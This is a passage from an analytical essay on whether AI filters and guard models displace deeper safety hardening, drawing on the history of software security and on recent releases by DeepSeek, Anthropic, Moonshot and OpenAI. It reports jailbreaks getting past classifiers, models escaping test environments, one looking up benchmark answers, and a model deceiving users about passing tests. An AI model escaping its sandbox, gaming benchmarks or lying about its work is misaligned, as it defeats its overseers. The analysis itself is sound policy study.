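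Other kinds of protection have produced more compensation than seat belts. Maheshri and Winston cite a 2006 study they co-wrote, in which riskier driving appeared to offset the benefits of early airbags and antilock brakes. Essential Scholars' *Essential UCLA School of Economics* (2023) describes research on NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, after it made head-and-neck restraints compulsory. Serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared, and accidents per race increased. The evidence on bicycle helmets is mixed. The literature review in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* describes one study that found no effect on cyclists' speed and others that found that men, but not women, rode faster with a helmet on.

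The racing drivers may be a better guide to AI companies than ordinary motorists are. Driving faster saves a commuter a few minutes, but it may win a racing driver the race, just as releasing a more capable product before its rivals may win a company the market. A company is also less exposed to harm from its own failures than any driver is. But it can keep records of failures and employ people to study them, so it is less likely to misjudge its risks out of habit or overconfidence. Seat-belt data can't show which of these differences matters more.

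Even modest compensation could matter, because substitution may already have used up most of a filter's benefit. In the toy model with *a* = 0.6, a filter that stops half of failures would cut residual risk from 0.40*p* to 0.20*p* if hardening stayed the same, and risky uses would have to double to cancel that gain. But once the deployer cuts hardening to 0.30, residual risk is 0.35*p*. Expanding risky uses by a third then returns the total to 0.40*p*, even if the deployer raises hardening to 0.40 in response to the extra risk.

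## What happened when software security relied on add-ons?

Organisations had to choose between securing their software and putting a guard in front of it long before they faced that choice with AI. The US Air Force was one of the first. In 1972 it wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers, because keeping classified and unclassified work apart wasted machines and staff time. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) put the cost at about $100 million a year. But a shared computer has to stop legitimate users from reading files above their clearance, and the operating systems of the time couldn't do that because their designers had planned for accidents rather than deliberate spying.

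### Penetrate and patch

The usual remedy was to have a "tiger team" try to break into a system, then repair the holes it found and declare the system secure. These repairs were patches in the usual software sense, changes to the product itself. The panel behind Anderson's study called this approach "futile" for keeping information at different levels of secrecy separate, and had an equally low opinion of adding security to a finished system. Every tiger team the panel knew of had managed to break in. The panel argued that even a failed attempt would show only that this particular team had found nothing.

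In one example, the owner and manufacturer of a large system responded to a break-in by making more than 250 changes, which took 10 to 15 person-years over six months. A second team then broke in with less than one person-week of effort.

The panel also estimated what different amounts of work on a system would cost, and what an attacker would then have to spend to break in.

| What the owner does | Cost to the owner | Cost to the attacker |
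|---|---|---|
| Leaves the system as it is | $0 | $3,000 |
| Repairs the known holes | $500,000 | $8,000 |
| Rewrites selected parts | $1.5–2.5 million | $100,000–250,000 |
| Redesigns and rewrites everything | $10 million | blocked |

Repairing known holes costs the owner $100 for every dollar it adds to the attacker's costs. For a partial rewrite, the figure is between $6 and $26. These are rough guesses by a panel that was asking for a research budget. But the panel assumed an attacker could take up to three months to find a new hole in a repaired system, and the second team in the example needed less than a week, so the panel may have overestimated the value of repairs.

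Roger Schell, the Air Force officer who managed the 1972 study, later explained why repairs worked so badly. In *Computer Security* (Schell, 1979), he described break-ins he had taken part in, including one into Multics, a Honeywell system with the best security design his team had met. Honeywell produced a new version that corrected every flaw the team had reported, but the team broke in again through a hole that the corrections had created. Schell thought this was to be expected, because most holes come from honest mistakes in a difficult design problem, and the person who repairs one can easily make another. New attackers also tend to find holes that earlier ones missed, and they need only one. He called this process the "penetrate and patch treadmill".

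The panel's alternative was a security kernel, a small set of programs and hardware that checks every attempt to read or change data against a list of what each user may do. It had to be tamper-proof, run on every such attempt, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Schell wrote that with a correct kernel, the rest of the operating system could contain bugs, or even deliberately planted trap doors, without exposing any secrets.

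This complicates the usual lesson that security must be built in and can't be added. The kernel was itself a kind of checkpoint, and it let engineers leave most of the system unreliable. The panel objected to a checkpoint that nobody could show to be complete. Honeywell's GCOS III operating system, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, was far too big to meet that standard.

The break-ins did little to change the Air Force's behaviour. By 1979 it had ended its kernel programme, with $8 million of work complete and about $10 million still to do. Schell was not neutral about this, but his explanation is plausible. He said officials wanted examples of enemies caught exploiting the flaws, though a competent enemy would avoid being caught. He also said the offices that approved a computer's security were not responsible if it later failed.

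### Firewalls and the machines behind them

A network firewall sits between an organisation's computers and the Internet and passes only approved traffic. *The Design of a Secure Internet Gateway* (Cheswick, 1990) explains why AT&T needed its early firewall. A scan of 1,300 machines inside Bell Labs, the company's research arm, found more than 300 with at least one well-known security hole. The scan took place around the time of the Internet Worm, a program that spread from machine to machine in November 1988. AT&T's gateway kept the worm out, but the company was also lucky, because it had a second, unguarded connection.

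Cheswick described the arrangement as "a sort of crunchy shell around a soft, chewy center". He attributed the machines' weakness to scattered administration and to researchers who installed an operating system and then forgot about it. People have since repeated his phrase as a warning that firewalls make organisations careless, which he didn't claim. His team continued to scan the internal machines and pester their administrators, and nobody seems to have measured whether those administrators became lazier after the gateway was installed. The Bell Labs scan is therefore good evidence that weak machines can sit behind a strong gateway, but not that the gateway caused their weakness.

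By 1994 firewalls had become "a very emotional topic", according to *Report of IAB Workshop on Security in the Internet Architecture* (Braden, Clark and colleagues, 1994). The workshop brought together about thirty Internet specialists. Critics there said that firewalls created a false sense of security and led to lax security practice behind them. They also said that insiders, whom a firewall does not stop, committed much of the computer crime in companies. Defenders replied that a firewall was an extra safeguard and that nobody should treat it as a substitute for looking after the machines.

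Braden and colleagues also worked out that the best-protected machine in an organisation gains almost nothing from a firewall and loses some of its connection to the outside world. A badly run machine gets much better protection with little or no downside. A firewall therefore extends the organisation's best security to all its machines, which helps most when many of them are neglected. The toy model of a deployer with a free filter produced a similar result.

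Both sides could agree that firewalls compensated for failings elsewhere, which Bellovin (1994), in *Security Concerns for IPng*, located in software engineering and system administration. He concluded that firewalls would be around for a long time, since a better network protocol would not make the programs on each machine any less buggy. Three years later, engineers at another workshop, summarised in *Report of the IAB Security Architecture Workshop* (Bellovin, 1998), agreed that security had to be designed in from the beginning, but they did not control the budgets of the companies that sold the software.

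### The payment-card rule

The closest precedent for cheap AI guardrails is a rule for shopping websites. Visa, MasterCard and other big card companies set up the PCI Security Standards Council to write security requirements for businesses that handle card data. One danger was SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a website's form and the website runs them. A merchant can remove the flaw by finding and correcting the faulty code, or it can install a web application firewall, which blocks incoming requests that look like attacks.

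The early wording of Requirement 6.6 of the Council's standard, PCI DSS, allowed a merchant either to have a specialist organisation review its custom code for common vulnerabilities or to put a firewall in front of the application. The rule became compulsory on 30 June 2008.

In *Is PCI 6.6 good for web application firewalls?*, Ristic (2008), who made a living from web application firewalls and thought them a remarkable technology, feared that some organisations would install one and never really use it. He expected most to choose a firewall over a long and expensive code review, but only because it was "the less ugly choice". In InternetNews' *The Tangled Web of PCI Compliance*, a firewall vendor quoted $7,500 for a moderate-sized product and asked how many lines of code a merchant could get reviewed for that price.

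The PCI Security Standards Council's *Application Reviews and Web Application Firewalls Clarified* (2008) said that merchants would ideally use both application reviews and a firewall, but that cost and complexity might make this infeasible. It also warned that a firewall "does not eliminate the need" for secure software development, which was a separate requirement. SC Media's *Good web application security requires multiple approaches* describes considerable confusion that year about whether merchants with a firewall still had to write secure applications at all.

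The review option became cheaper too. By the spring of 2008, the PCI Security Standards Council had divided it into four alternatives, according to its *PCI SSC Issues Information Supplements*. The October guidance allowed a qualified employee to run an automated scanner against the website, though the merchant still had to correct what the scanner found. Because merchants could choose a scan instead of a firewall or an expert's line-by-line code review, it is harder to say how much hardening the firewall option displaced.

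There is little documentation of how merchants chose between reviews and firewalls. Verizon (2015), whose staff assess companies against the standard, found that 93% met requirement 6.6 in 2014, but did not separate the two routes. Its guidance does show why a merchant might prefer a firewall. Merchants that relied on reviews had to repeat them at least once a year and after any change to the application, while those with a firewall did not. Verizon also observed that management is accountable for known flaws left unfixed, and presented the firewall as "eliminating the accountability issue" while giving the company time to fix the code.

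That time can be valuable because the original programmers may have left, the source code may be missing, and a hurried repair can introduce a new flaw. The worry is that once the firewall protects people from blame, nobody has a strong reason to repair the software itself.

WhiteHat Security's *Website Security Statistics Report* (2013) has the best available data on whether firewall owners fixed their code. WhiteHat, which sold website scanning, compared its scan results with survey answers from 76 customers, 55% of whom had a web application firewall in some state of deployment. The websites of customers with a firewall had 11% more serious vulnerabilities than those of customers without one. Customers with a firewall also took longer to fix vulnerabilities and fixed a smaller share of them. This suggests that they used firewalls as a substitute for fixing code, though the survey's data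 on other practices give reason to doubt it.

| Practice | Vulnerabilities | Speed of fixing | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web application firewall | 11% more | 8% slower | 7% lower |
| Automated analysis of source code | 15% more | 26% slower | 4% lower |
| Shared library of security controls | 64% more | 27% slower | 9% higher |
| Security training for programmers | 40% fewer | 59% faster | 12% lower |

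Firms that used source-code analysis or shared security libraries, which are forms of hardening, had even more vulnerabilities than firms with firewalls. This is probably because companies with bad websites buy whatever help they can find, which is one of the explanations WhiteHat suggested. Customers that had suffered a breach had 51% fewer vulnerabilities than those that had not, perhaps because the breach had frightened them into action. The survey is compatible with firewalls making firms complacent, but it is almost equally compatible with firewalls having no effect.

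The same customers gave compliance as both their main reason for fixing vulnerabilities and the main reason that vulnerabilities went unfixed. WhiteHat's explanation was that money spent on satisfying the rules leaves none for anything more effective. A pass mark would be expected to have this effect, but WhiteHat sells scans and so has a commercial interest in its slogan that the world needs "more secure software, NOT more security software".

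Verizon's figures are some evidence that companies did not simply substitute firewalls for secure development. The share of companies that met the standard's separate requirement for secure development rose from under half in 2012 to 96% in 2014, while compliance with 6.6 was also rising, so merchants were doing more of both, at least on paper. Only 16% of breached companies met the whole group of requirements on secure systems and applications, against 64% of the companies that Verizon assessed. Dark Reading reported a similar pattern from a 2011 Ponemon Institute survey, in which 64% of compliant organisations and 38% of others had gone two years without a breach of card data. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the firewall, and careful companies probably comply more and suffer fewer breaches because they are careful.

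The Council eventually ended the choice by making the add-on compulsory, which critics of firewalls might not have predicted. Version 3.0 of the standard gave merchants more freedom over which technical product to use. Version 4.0, published in March 2022, kept the two options only until 31 March 2025. Since then, every merchant with a public-facing web application has needed an automated tool that detects and blocks attacks, which in practice usually means a web application firewall. A separate requirement makes merchants review custom software for vulnerabilities before release, so they can no longer use the add-on to avoid other security work. This resembles the two-floor rule in the game between a model's developer and a specialist, except that here both floors apply to the same company.

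### Microsoft moves the work into the product

On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, sent all employees a memo on what he called Trustworthy Computing, telling them to put security ahead of new features whenever the two conflicted. The year before, the Code Red and Nimda worms had spread through Microsoft's web-server software and caused its customers expensive problems. Microsoft soon halted work on Windows for about two months while thousands of engineers took security training and searched the existing code for flaws.

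In 2004 Microsoft made the Security Development Lifecycle compulsory for most of its products. While designing a product, engineers had to work out how someone might attack it. They also had to run tools that look for dangerous patterns in the code and pass a final security review before release. Steven Lipner, who had sat on Anderson's panel in 1972, was one of the people in charge.

The most quoted result comes from Jeff Jones, a Microsoft employee, in *Windows Vista One Year Vulnerability Report* (2008). He counted 66 publicly known vulnerabilities in Windows Vista during its first year, compared with 119 for Windows XP, which had come out just before the memo. This 45% fall is encouraging but not conclusive, because vulnerability counts depend on how many people look for flaws, how hard they look and whether they publish what they find, and all of this changed between 2001 and 2007. Counts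 also give minor and disastrous flaws equal weight. The pause in 2002 also missed important flaws. Windows Server 2003, the first server version released after it, contained the flaw that the Blaster worm exploited in August 2003.

Blaster got inside many companies despite their firewalls, often on laptops that employees had connected to the Internet elsewhere. Critics had warned that the computers behind these firewalls were poorly protected. Microsoft is the standard example of a vendor that turned to hardening, but it responded with more add-ons as well as better code. In 2004, an update to Windows XP switched on a firewall in each computer by default.

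Microsoft changed and the Air Force did not, probably because at Microsoft the damage reached the people who controlled the code. Microsoft's customers were angry and could delay their next purchase or move to a competitor's server. The Air Force's approving offices faced no such pressure.

Two econometric studies support the idea that outside pressure makes vendors patch faster. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) examined how long vendors took to patch known flaws. Once a flaw became public, its vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster. *Competition and Patching of Security Vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman, Nandkumar and Telang, 2010) examined flaws shared by several vendors. A vendor tended to patch faster when more of the other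 vendors were affected, even if they sold to different markets.

Both studies measure how fast vendors repair flaws, not how many they ship. Quick repair may even encourage early release, as in the theory of selling first and fixing later. Attackers also learn of a flaw from its publication before some customers have installed the repair. Still, the results suggest one way an add-on could slow hardening. If a filter keeps a flaw from causing visible trouble, the vendor is under less pressure to repair it.

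Governments have since tried to put pressure on software makers too. In April 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), with the FBI, the National Security Agency and several foreign partners, published "secure by design" guidance asking software makers to take responsibility for their customers' security. In May 2024, 68 companies became the first to sign a follow-up pledge, with goals such as eliminating whole classes of vulnerability, including SQL injection. The pledge is voluntary and carries no fines.

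The European Union went further with the Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024. The Act does not forbid security add-ons, but it makes manufacturers responsible for flaws in the product itself. Manufacturers of most software and connected devices must sell them without known exploitable vulnerabilities and deal with new ones throughout a support period, normally at least five years. The Act requires them to report actively exploited vulnerabilities from 11 September 2026 and to meet most of the other duties from 11 December 2027. Fines for breaching the main security requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

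### Why a model is harder to repair than a program

A rule against known exploitable vulnerabilities makes sense for ordinary software because engineers can usually remove them. If a form lets users pass commands to the database, a programmer can find the line responsible and rewrite it so that the database treats everything in the form as plain text. That stops the attack however the attacker words it. When a language model explains a poison to someone who claims to be writing a novel, there is no such line to rewrite, because the answer depends on billions of weights that also produce the model's useful answers. Training can make the bad answer rarer, but a developer can't normally show that it is gone.

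The lesson of 1972 therefore applies to hardening as well as to filters. AI developers practice penetrate and patch on a model's weights when they hire red teams, the modern equivalent of tiger teams, train the model to resist the attacks they find, and invite them to try again. Anderson's panel could reject this practice because it had an alternative, a kernel whose designers could prove that it worked. Nobody can yet build a general-purpose language model with a comparable proof of safety. A filter is therefore a more reasonable choice for an AI company than a firewall was for a merchant, because the merchant could have removed a flaw for good, whereas the AI company's alternative would usually only reduce risk by an uncertain amount.

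Software security is a better guide to AI companies' incentives than to their engineering. In both industries, an add-on is quick to buy and easy to show to an auditor, while the benefit of deeper work is hard to see. A merchant could leave a flaw in its code because an add-on made the flaw less embarrassing, and an AI company can leave a weakness in its model because of a filter for the same reason.

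The kernel's three conditions are also a useful test for AI add-ons. A company that hosts its own model can make sure that a guard model runs on every request and that users can't alter it. But a guard model with billions of weights is much too large to analyse completely, and there is no exact definition of "harmful" to check it against, whereas a kernel can be checked against a list of who may open which file. Some simpler patches do better, such as a few lines of ordinary code that reject any refund above $50 when a support chatbot can issue refunds. Engineers can read and test those lines in an afternoon, and prompts can't change them.

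## Do AI developers release models that only filters make acceptable?

Until the spring of 2025, the companies with the most capable AI models all tested whether their models could give serious help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, and reported that they could not. Within a few months, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all dropped that argument. They now said that their best models might help extremists, though not governments, to make such weapons, but that the danger was contained by filters to block dangerous replies and security to stop thieves from copying the models' weights.

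Anthropic and OpenAI described their filters and published tests of them. Google DeepMind published almost nothing about its filters, and xAI said it had filters for its Grok models but did not explain what they were.

Bloomberg Businessweek reports that in February 2025, days before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior safety staff at Anthropic warned Dario Amodei, the chief executive, that without the right safeguards people could use the model to help create bioweapons. Competitors were rushing out models at the time.

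Instead of relying on a filter, a developer in this position can hold the model back, offer it only to vetted customers, try to train the dangerous ability out of it, or release it without safeguards. A filter causes a release only if the developer would otherwise have held the model back, and it displaces hardening only if the developer would otherwise have hardened the model. Nobody can observe what a company would have done, so any claim that a filter had either effect is an inference, and such inferences are much stronger for some companies than for others.

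### What a release needs when it rests on a filter

A broken filter does more than embarrass the developer if the model can help with a weapon and the developer hasn't hardened it against that danger, because users can then get all the help the model can give. The filter therefore has to work on every route to the model, including the cloud services that resell it. The weights also have to stay secret, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the filter. For the same reason, a developer that publishes its weights can't base its safety argument on a filter.

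This arrangement changes what a developer gains from its safety spending. When a finished model can't launch until its filter is ready, every week of work on the filter brings revenue closer. Hardening the model itself brings the launch forward only if it reduces what the filter must catch. A company could therefore sincerely care about safety and spend a great deal on it, while putting very little of that money into the underlying model.

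### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and also offered the model through its own chatbot. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI Team, 2025) includes a safety report that compares results for the same model with and without its filter, a comparison few developers publish.

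The filter, which DeepSeek calls a risk control system, has two stages. After each exchange, it compares the user's message with a list of keywords that often appear in risky conversations. If it finds a match, it sends the message and R1's reply to DeepSeek-V3, an older general-purpose model, along with eleven safety standards. V3 lists any standards the reply breaks, and the system uses this review to decide whether to withdraw the exchange. The standards cover drugs, weapons and hate speech, but also investment tips and false promises of service upgrades.

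This patch takes little compute, because keyword matching needs almost none and the second model reads only the conversations that the first stage flags. But the first stage checks the user's words and not the reply, so if a user gets a harmful answer without using a listed word, V3 never reviews it.

DeepSeek tested the system on 1,120 questions its staff wrote, 20 in Chinese and the same 20 in English for each of 28 kinds of risk. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, classified each reply as unsafe, safe or a refusal, and its labels matched those of human judges on more than 95% of a sample. The last column here is 100% minus the other two.

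| System | Unsafe | Refused | Answered safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 25.2% | 5.6% | 69.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with risk control | 8.5% | 27.3% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 17.6% | 8.1% | 74.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with risk control | 5.3% | 25.4% | 69.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% | 85.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% | 40.6% |

The filter removed about two-thirds of R1's unsafe replies. In the toy model of hardening and filters, a filter that strong lowers residual risk for any deployer that would otherwise have removed less than about three-quarters of its failures by hardening the model. Unsafe replies fell by about 187 but refusals rose by about 243, so the filter also turned roughly 56 answers that the judge had considered safe into refusals.

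Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to the same unsafe rate with far fewer refusals, because it usually answered risky questions with a suitable warning. A filter like DeepSeek's can't do that, since it can only withdraw an answer that R1 has already written. The comparison suggests that more safety training would have served DeepSeek's users better than the filter did. But the other companies' models may also have had filters, which the report doesn't describe, and the DeepSeek-AI Team suspects that a filter caused o1's refusals.

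On HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, R1's safety score was 35.0 without the filter and 89.3 with it. DeepSeek counted every refusal by the filter as a safe response, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100. DeepSeek blamed the low score on copyright questions, such as a request for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World", but these can't fully explain it. They make up 100 of the 400 text prompts in the standard HarmBench set, so a model that failed only those would still score 75. The reasoning that R1 writes out before it answers also lowered the score. With that reasoning hidden, R1 scored 58.0 without the filter.

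None of this protection came with the weights. DeepSeek recommended that developers offering R1 as a service build a similar control, and noted that they could adapt the safety standards to their own needs.

DeepSeek would almost certainly have published R1's weights even if filters did not exist, because it published them with no filter attached. The timing also supports this: DeepSeek collected the benchmark results used in the safety report in April 2025, three months after the release, so these tests at least can't have been the reason for it. R1's weights are therefore not an example of a release effect.

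The chatbot is harder to judge. A public chatbot in China has to satisfy the government's content rules, and DeepSeek seems to have written some of the eleven standards, such as one against glorifying "counter-mainstream culture", with those rules in mind. The filter was probably a substitute for hardening. DeepSeek had strong reasons to launch and could not realistically ignore the rules, so without a filter it would probably have trained R1 to refuse more.

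The comparison with V3 offers some support for this. DeepSeek trained both models from the same starting point, yet R1, the newer model, gave unsafe replies to 25.2% of the questions and V3 to 17.6%. On questions about harmful behaviour, such as self-harm or invasion of privacy, the rates were 32.5% and 17.5%. The filter reduced R1's overall unsafe rate to about half that of the unfiltered V3. A company without a filter might have found the increase harder to accept. But the report doesn't say that DeepSeek cut its safety training because it had a filter, and the company did some hardening. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes its statement that it screens hate speech, pornography and violence out of its raw training data.

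### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Anthropic has come closer than any other developer to saying outright that a filter allowed it to release a model. In April 2026 it unveiled Claude Mythos but said it could not share the model with the public because hackers could use it to break into computer networks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026). It gave a preview only to a small group of organisations that defend networks or maintain critical software. Anthropic said at the time that it hoped to offer everyone the same level of capability once its safeguards were strong enough to prevent misuse.

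About two months later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected cyberdefenders. Both were the same underlying model with different filters. Fable came with new classifiers, Anthropic's term for guard models, designed to detect requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. If a classifier flagged a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic lifted some of these restrictions for Mythos users.

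Anthropic said in the launch announcement that its priority was to release Fable safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards", so most questions about biology and chemistry went to the older model for the time being. The filter allowed an earlier launch, but some users got worse answers. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August the company had cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, though it still barred work in areas such as virology and toxicology. This fits the plan the company announced in June, but one would also expect it from a company whose customers complain about false alarms and rarely see the attacks a filter stops. The number of blocks isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

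Fable's filters are very different from the add-ons that a retailer can rent for a few hundred dollars a month, and they are cheap only relative to the revenue that depends on them. Anthropic spent months on them. It ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws, and more than 1,000 hours of testing turned up no universal jailbreak, meaning a single trick that gets almost any forbidden request past the safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, did make progress towards one in a short first attempt. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, to investigate attacks.

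That dependence soon forced Anthropic to suspend access to both models until around the start of July. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a jailbreak had prompted the US government to impose export controls, and that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. One way around a filter would hardly have justified export controls if the government had believed the underlying model was harmless.

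A filter that blocks 99% of attempts can still let a persistent attacker through. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a company can close the account of someone who keeps trying. Anthropic's stated aim was therefore to make jailbreaks take enough time and effort that it could catch attackers before they did large-scale damage. It accepted that preventing all universal jailbreaks was probably impossible.

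Anthropic has kept the two-product arrangement. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the latter from November, each describe one model with two levels of safeguards. The second announcement says Fable's safeguards allow the company "to make it available to all users".

Anthropic's behaviour in April is the best evidence of what it would have done without good enough filters, because that was roughly its situation then. It kept the model from the public and sold access to a few vetted organisations. The filters may not have been the only reason for the timing of the general release, since other things changed between April and June, including the price, which fell by more than half. But Anthropic said in April that it was waiting for good enough filters and said in June that it had them, which is strong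 evidence that the filters caused the release.

It is much less clear that the filters displaced hardening. The obvious way to harden a model against use in cyberattacks is to remove its knowledge of how to carry them out, but that would have ruined Mythos for the defenders who were paying for that knowledge. Someone who wants to fix a flaw in a program and someone who wants to exploit it can ask the same question, and a company can tell them apart more easily by checking who they are than by retraining the model. So without filters, the public would probably not have gotten Fable and would have kept using Opus 4.8.

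In that case the filters added risk. They also brought large benefits. In early testing, Fable 5 spent a day on a change across 50 million lines of code at the payments company Stripe, a job that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Customers get those benefits, while the damage from a successful jailbreak would fall mostly on others, such as a hospital whose network an attacker has broken into.

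### A pause until the filters improve

On 30 November 2026, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, disclosing several delays that news reports have sometimes confused with one another. The one that got the most attention was a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for Anthropic's next model. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no particular incident prompted it and that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match human intentions).

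In a separate delay, Anthropic held back models it had already trained. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He said the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" he thought more capable models required. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also reports the pause.

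The pause is evidence for two claims that seem to conflict. Anthropic is holding models back until it has a good enough filter and intends to release them then, which supports the worry about release effects. But the pause also shows a filter requirement delaying a release. Anthropic had models to sell and held them back because it judged its filters inadequate, which it would not have done if its managers treated filters merely as an excuse to launch.

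Whether filters mainly speed up releases or restrain them depends on what Anthropic would do without them. If it would keep such models from the public indefinitely, as it did with Mythos in April, then filters speed up releases overall, even though they sometimes delay one. If competition would eventually force it to release them unprotected, then requiring filters restrains it. The April episode supports the first possibility, but it lasted only about two months, and a company might not wait two years.

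Anthropic also sets this standard itself and decides when it has met it. It does allow some outside scrutiny, having given evaluators from organisations such as METR and SecureBio what Johnson describes as "employee-like access". But a company can most easily keep to its own standard when failing to meet it does the business little harm, and investors do not seem to have minded the pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares jumped on the news, eleven days after their stock-market debut. One day's trading is weak evidence, especially since the essay contained much else that could have moved the price. A year-long pause while a competitor sold a better model would be a harder test of whether Anthropic keeps to its standard.

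Anthropic has also kept working on the models themselves while relying on filters. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that make its models more capable to projects that include alignment. The move followed a summer in which models from several companies escaped their test environments and, in some cases, hacked into real systems. It counts against the simplest version of the substitution story, in which a company with good filters loses interest in the underlying model. But it doesn't show whether Anthropic would have acted sooner without filters.

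### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Beijing company Moonshot faced a similar danger in October 2026 but handled it differently. Its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was very good at hacking, and the company planned to publish the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data before the release because it did not want to extend what freely available models could do.

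On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without these cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but prevented only about a sixth of the increase over K3 in the share solved. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with a great deal of further training, so one reason may be that removing material from the later training would not remove what K3 had already learned.

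Fable's filters seem far more effective. In Anthropic's tests, they kept the model from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks when nobody tried to get around them. But those filters protect people only while Anthropic controls the model. Moonshot's smaller reduction applies to everyone who downloads the weights, even after Moonshot has lost control over what they do with them.

A competitor's score helps explain why Moonshot may have thought a small cut was worthwhile. DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the same tasks. A Kimi model that solved 90.5% would have been a better free tool for hackers than DeepSeek's, but one that solved 81% was slightly worse. A determined attacker could already download DeepSeek's model, so the cut was large enough by Moonshot's stated standard. But that standard gets weaker each time another company publishes a more dangerous model.

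Moonshot might well have kept the hacking material in if it could have relied on a filter. The company gave the open release as its reason for the cuts, and a filter can't protect published weights. Anthropic, which keeps its weights secret, chose filters for much the same danger. These facts make it plausible that Moonshot hardened its model because it couldn't rely on a patch, as the theory of substitution would predict. But this is one company's decision, and Moonshot had other reasons to look responsible. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) describes growing fears that AI would greatly boost hacking. The White House had accused the company in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and in August Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

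DeepSeek's earlier decision is the main reason for caution about concluding that openness alone makes companies harden their models. DeepSeek also published weights that no filter could protect, but instead of hardening R1 further, it advised other developers to build a filter. R1 would have been safer if openness alone were enough.

The two releases were 21 months apart, and the danger had changed by the second. Most of R1's unsafe replies were offensive, illegal or unwise, like much that is already on the Internet. A model that can break into real computer systems is more dangerous to give away. It is also easier to remove a fairly distinct body of material, such as instructions for cyberattacks, than to retrain a model's judgement across 28 kinds of risk. Any of these differences could explain the two companies' choices, as could a difference in their priorities.

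### GPT-6.1 Astra

Filters on dangerous topics can't make every unsafe model acceptable. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The model was reportedly more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised.

An ordinary content filter would be almost useless against these faults. Suppose a programmer asks a model to fix a bug, and the model falsely replies that it has done so and that all the tests pass. A guard model that screens for poisons, hate speech or attack code would find nothing to flag in that reply, and could detect the lie only by running the tests itself.

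OpenAI would therefore probably have shelved the model whether or not content filters existed, since it had such filters and shelved the model anyway. This suggests a limit on the release effect. Filters make a release possible when the danger is that a user will ask for something terrible, but not when the danger is that the model will misbehave on an ordinary request. Amodei (2026) makes a similar distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that the risk of misuse depends on developers' safeguards, while the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can look inside it and whether they are willing to hold it back.

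Other kinds of patch could weaken that limit. A monitor that checks an agent's actions, or a rule that denies it access to certain files, can contain a model that oversteps its instructions without making it better behaved. Anthropic has already used such measures this way internally. According to the passage Johnson quotes, it delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring and controls. If such monitors become good enough, a developer with a model like GPT-6.1 Astra may be able to release it with its faults contained, and will then have to decide whether to correct them before release.

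## How do companies that build on others' models use guardrails?

A company like the retailer with the support chatbot has several ways to deal with the risks of a model that someone else trained. It can pay for a better-behaved model, add a guardrail or, in some cases, fine-tune a model. It can also narrow the product, so that the chatbot answers questions about deliveries and passes anything about chemicals to a person. Or it can rely on whatever safeguards the developer and the cloud provider have already supplied.

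A cheap guardrail could make a company that builds on another's model less careful about which model it chooses. It could also lead the company to offer a broader product than it would have without the guardrail. For example, a retailer that would have kept its chatbot from giving cleaning advice may allow it once a filter is in place.

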